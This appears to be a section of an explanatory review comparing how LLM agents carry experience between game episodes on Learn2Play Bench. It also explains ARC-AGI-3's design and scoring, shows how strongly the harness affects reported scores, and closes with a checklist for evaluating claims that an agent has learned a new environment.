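Zhou and colleagues present WALL-E 2.0's short list of rules as an alternative to "memory-heavy inference", in which an agent keeps long records of its experience in its context. *Learn2Play Bench* compares several things that an agent could carry from one episode to the next:

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3, max | Kimi K3, mean | Opus 5, max | Opus 5, mean | GPT-5 Mini, max | GPT-5 Mini, mean |
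|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 31.9 | 53.4 | 36.6 | 48.7 | 30.5 |
| Complete histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 37.3 |
| Lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | 61.6 | 40.4 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 34.4 |
| A rewritten prompt and program (EvoTest) | 62.4 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 31.8 |
| General reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 59.9 | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 51.9 | 32.5 |
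| Workflows from successes (Agent Workflow Memory) | 56.1 | 37.0 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 47.0 | 28.9 |
| An OpenCode session | 68.5 | 50.2 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Leaving OpenCode aside for now, complete histories did best with Kimi K3, although EvoTest had the same mean and a maximum less than a point lower. Their lead over Reflexion and ReasoningBank was clearer, at almost eight points in the mean. With Opus 5, EvoTest and Reflexion had higher means and maximums than complete histories, but these differences could be due to chance. The results don't support a general preference for complete histories or summaries, but they do count against assuming that a summary is better than the record it came from.

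They also don't test WALL-E, because none of these methods checks its lessons by running them as code against past transitions. Without this check, EvoTest made the same mistake in GemForge as the agent described earlier. After one failed fusion, it wrote a prompt that ruled out combinations the agent had never tried, and the score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes.

WALL-E's check would probably have accepted this rule too, since no successful fusion in the record contradicted it. EvoBelief's conditions would have delayed the rule until the agent had tried other gems in another episode. An agent with the complete history could at least see that the rule was based on one attempt.

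The contents of the record also matter. Agent Workflow Memory keeps nothing from failed episodes, and it did little better than no memory with Kimi K3 and slightly worse on max with Opus 5. WorldMind's raw records, which lowered its score, also came only from successful attempts. I suspect failures are the most useful part of a history in a game with counterintuitive rules, but nobody ran the same agent with and without them.

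Zhou and colleagues have a stronger case on cost. With Opus 5, complete histories cost $3.09 per episode and Reflexion cost $0.79. With Kimi K3, they cost $0.59 and $0.30. Distilling doesn't always save money, though. EvoTest cost $0.66 with Kimi K3 because it generates so much text. The games also last only five or ten episodes, and an agent that works for months can't keep its complete history in context.

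A reasonable compromise is to write rules but link each one to the interactions it came from, as the benchmark's researchers suggest. The agent could then normally read only the short rule and go back to the interactions when a prediction fails.

### How much the harness matters

With Kimi K3 and Opus 5, OpenCode beat every memory method on both max and mean. The paper presents this as a general result, but GPT-5 Mini did worse in OpenCode than with no memory at all, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of the freedom OpenCode gave it.

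OpenCode keeps earlier episodes in its session, so it has much the same information as the agent with complete histories. It also lets the model decide when to review that information, do a calculation or check a plan, and it can carry out several actions from one response. Its lead shows that a capable model benefits from this flexibility. The comparison can't establish which way of storing experience is best, because the agents also differed in other ways.

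The coding harness also had a large effect. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, raised its max from 74.5 to 81.8 and cut the cost per episode from $2.57 to $0.65. Opus 5 in Claude Code slightly outscored the newer Opus 5.5 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol's max rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex. This 17-point gain is larger than the difference between complete histories and no memory for any of the three models.

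A developer who compares a new learning method in one harness with an old method in another may therefore be measuring the effect of the harness, even if both use the same backbone.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the agent even less information to start with. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to find out both what its actions do and what counts as winning.

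The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely on basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents with goals. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions, the designers considered the games probably too similar. Within a game, later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, so the agent has to apply what it learned to new layouts.

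There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Half of the private games form the semi-private set, which the Foundation uses to test companies' models. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for a completed level as

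(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median for the people who completed it. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%. The score for a level can exceed 100%, but only up to 115%. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

Suppose an agent matches the human median on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is

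(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 47%.

Actions taken to explore count as much as actions taken to win, so an agent scores higher if it learns from little experience. Thinking does not count toward the score. In the official tests, an agent also has to stop once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level.

At the launch, the best model scored 0.5%. These are later results for the semi-private set:

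| Model | Report | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2 | – |

*Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports the Opus 5 result, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

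The choice of harness affects the score more than the model's reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, mixed the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

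OpenAI had already found the effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the official harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. It also lost its oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model on the easier games, but the two conditions used the same weights and games and differed in how much of its earlier work the model could use.

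François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but excludes harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, he concedes that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. The Foundation has good reason to exclude custom harnesses, since one raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another.

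That result is also relevant to the objection in *Learn2Play Bench* that ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on visual ability. Opus 4.6 received the same kind of grid in both conditions, so difficulty seeing the grid wasn't what held it back, at least in that game.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores support

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the clearest evidence that a frozen model can learn an unfamiliar environment quickly. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best run cost about $340 per game, while human testers earned roughly $13 per game attempted.

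Astra's notes resemble the learned knowledge described in earlier sections. It recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate harness that let it run code, it wrote a simulator and planner for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what it observed. Nobody had given it a procedure in advance for writing, replaying and repairing programs for that game.

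Entries to the 2026 ARC Prize competition also combined rules with records. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its hypotheses with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, though Frieder credits many design choices together, not just the files. Faisal reports that another team won first prize for its paper on giving a model the complete history of a game and letting it search that history with code. Searching avoids most of the processing needed to reread the whole history at each step.

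ARC-AGI-3 only partly tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment. Its rules are new, but they build on basic ideas that a model already has, so they test whether it can overcome a wrong prior less directly than Mars or the lunch-stealing game does. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals. A developer could teach a model how such games usually work by training it on thousands of similar ones. The Foundation tries to exclude systems prepared this way, but outsiders can't easily check what a closed model was trained on.

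Even so, a model can't recall the particular rules of a private game it has never seen, so a score near 100% on 55 such games means it worked out their rules from its own actions.

### A checklist for claims of world alignment

1. Did the weights stay fixed while the agent learned?
2. Were the rules new to the model, or contrary to what it would expect? Its score before any experience is a useful check.
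3. Did an agent with no memory get the same number of attempts?
4. Did predictions improve on transitions that played no part in writing the rules? The count should include correct predictions that the rules spoiled.
5. Do the learned rules help more than rules from the wrong environment?
6. Does the improvement survive a new instance with the same rules?
7. Did every agent have the same model, harness and budget, including the cost of learning?
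8. Is the improvement larger than the variation between repeated runs?
9. Did the agent also complete more tasks? If it didn't, the evidence supports a claim about its predictions only.
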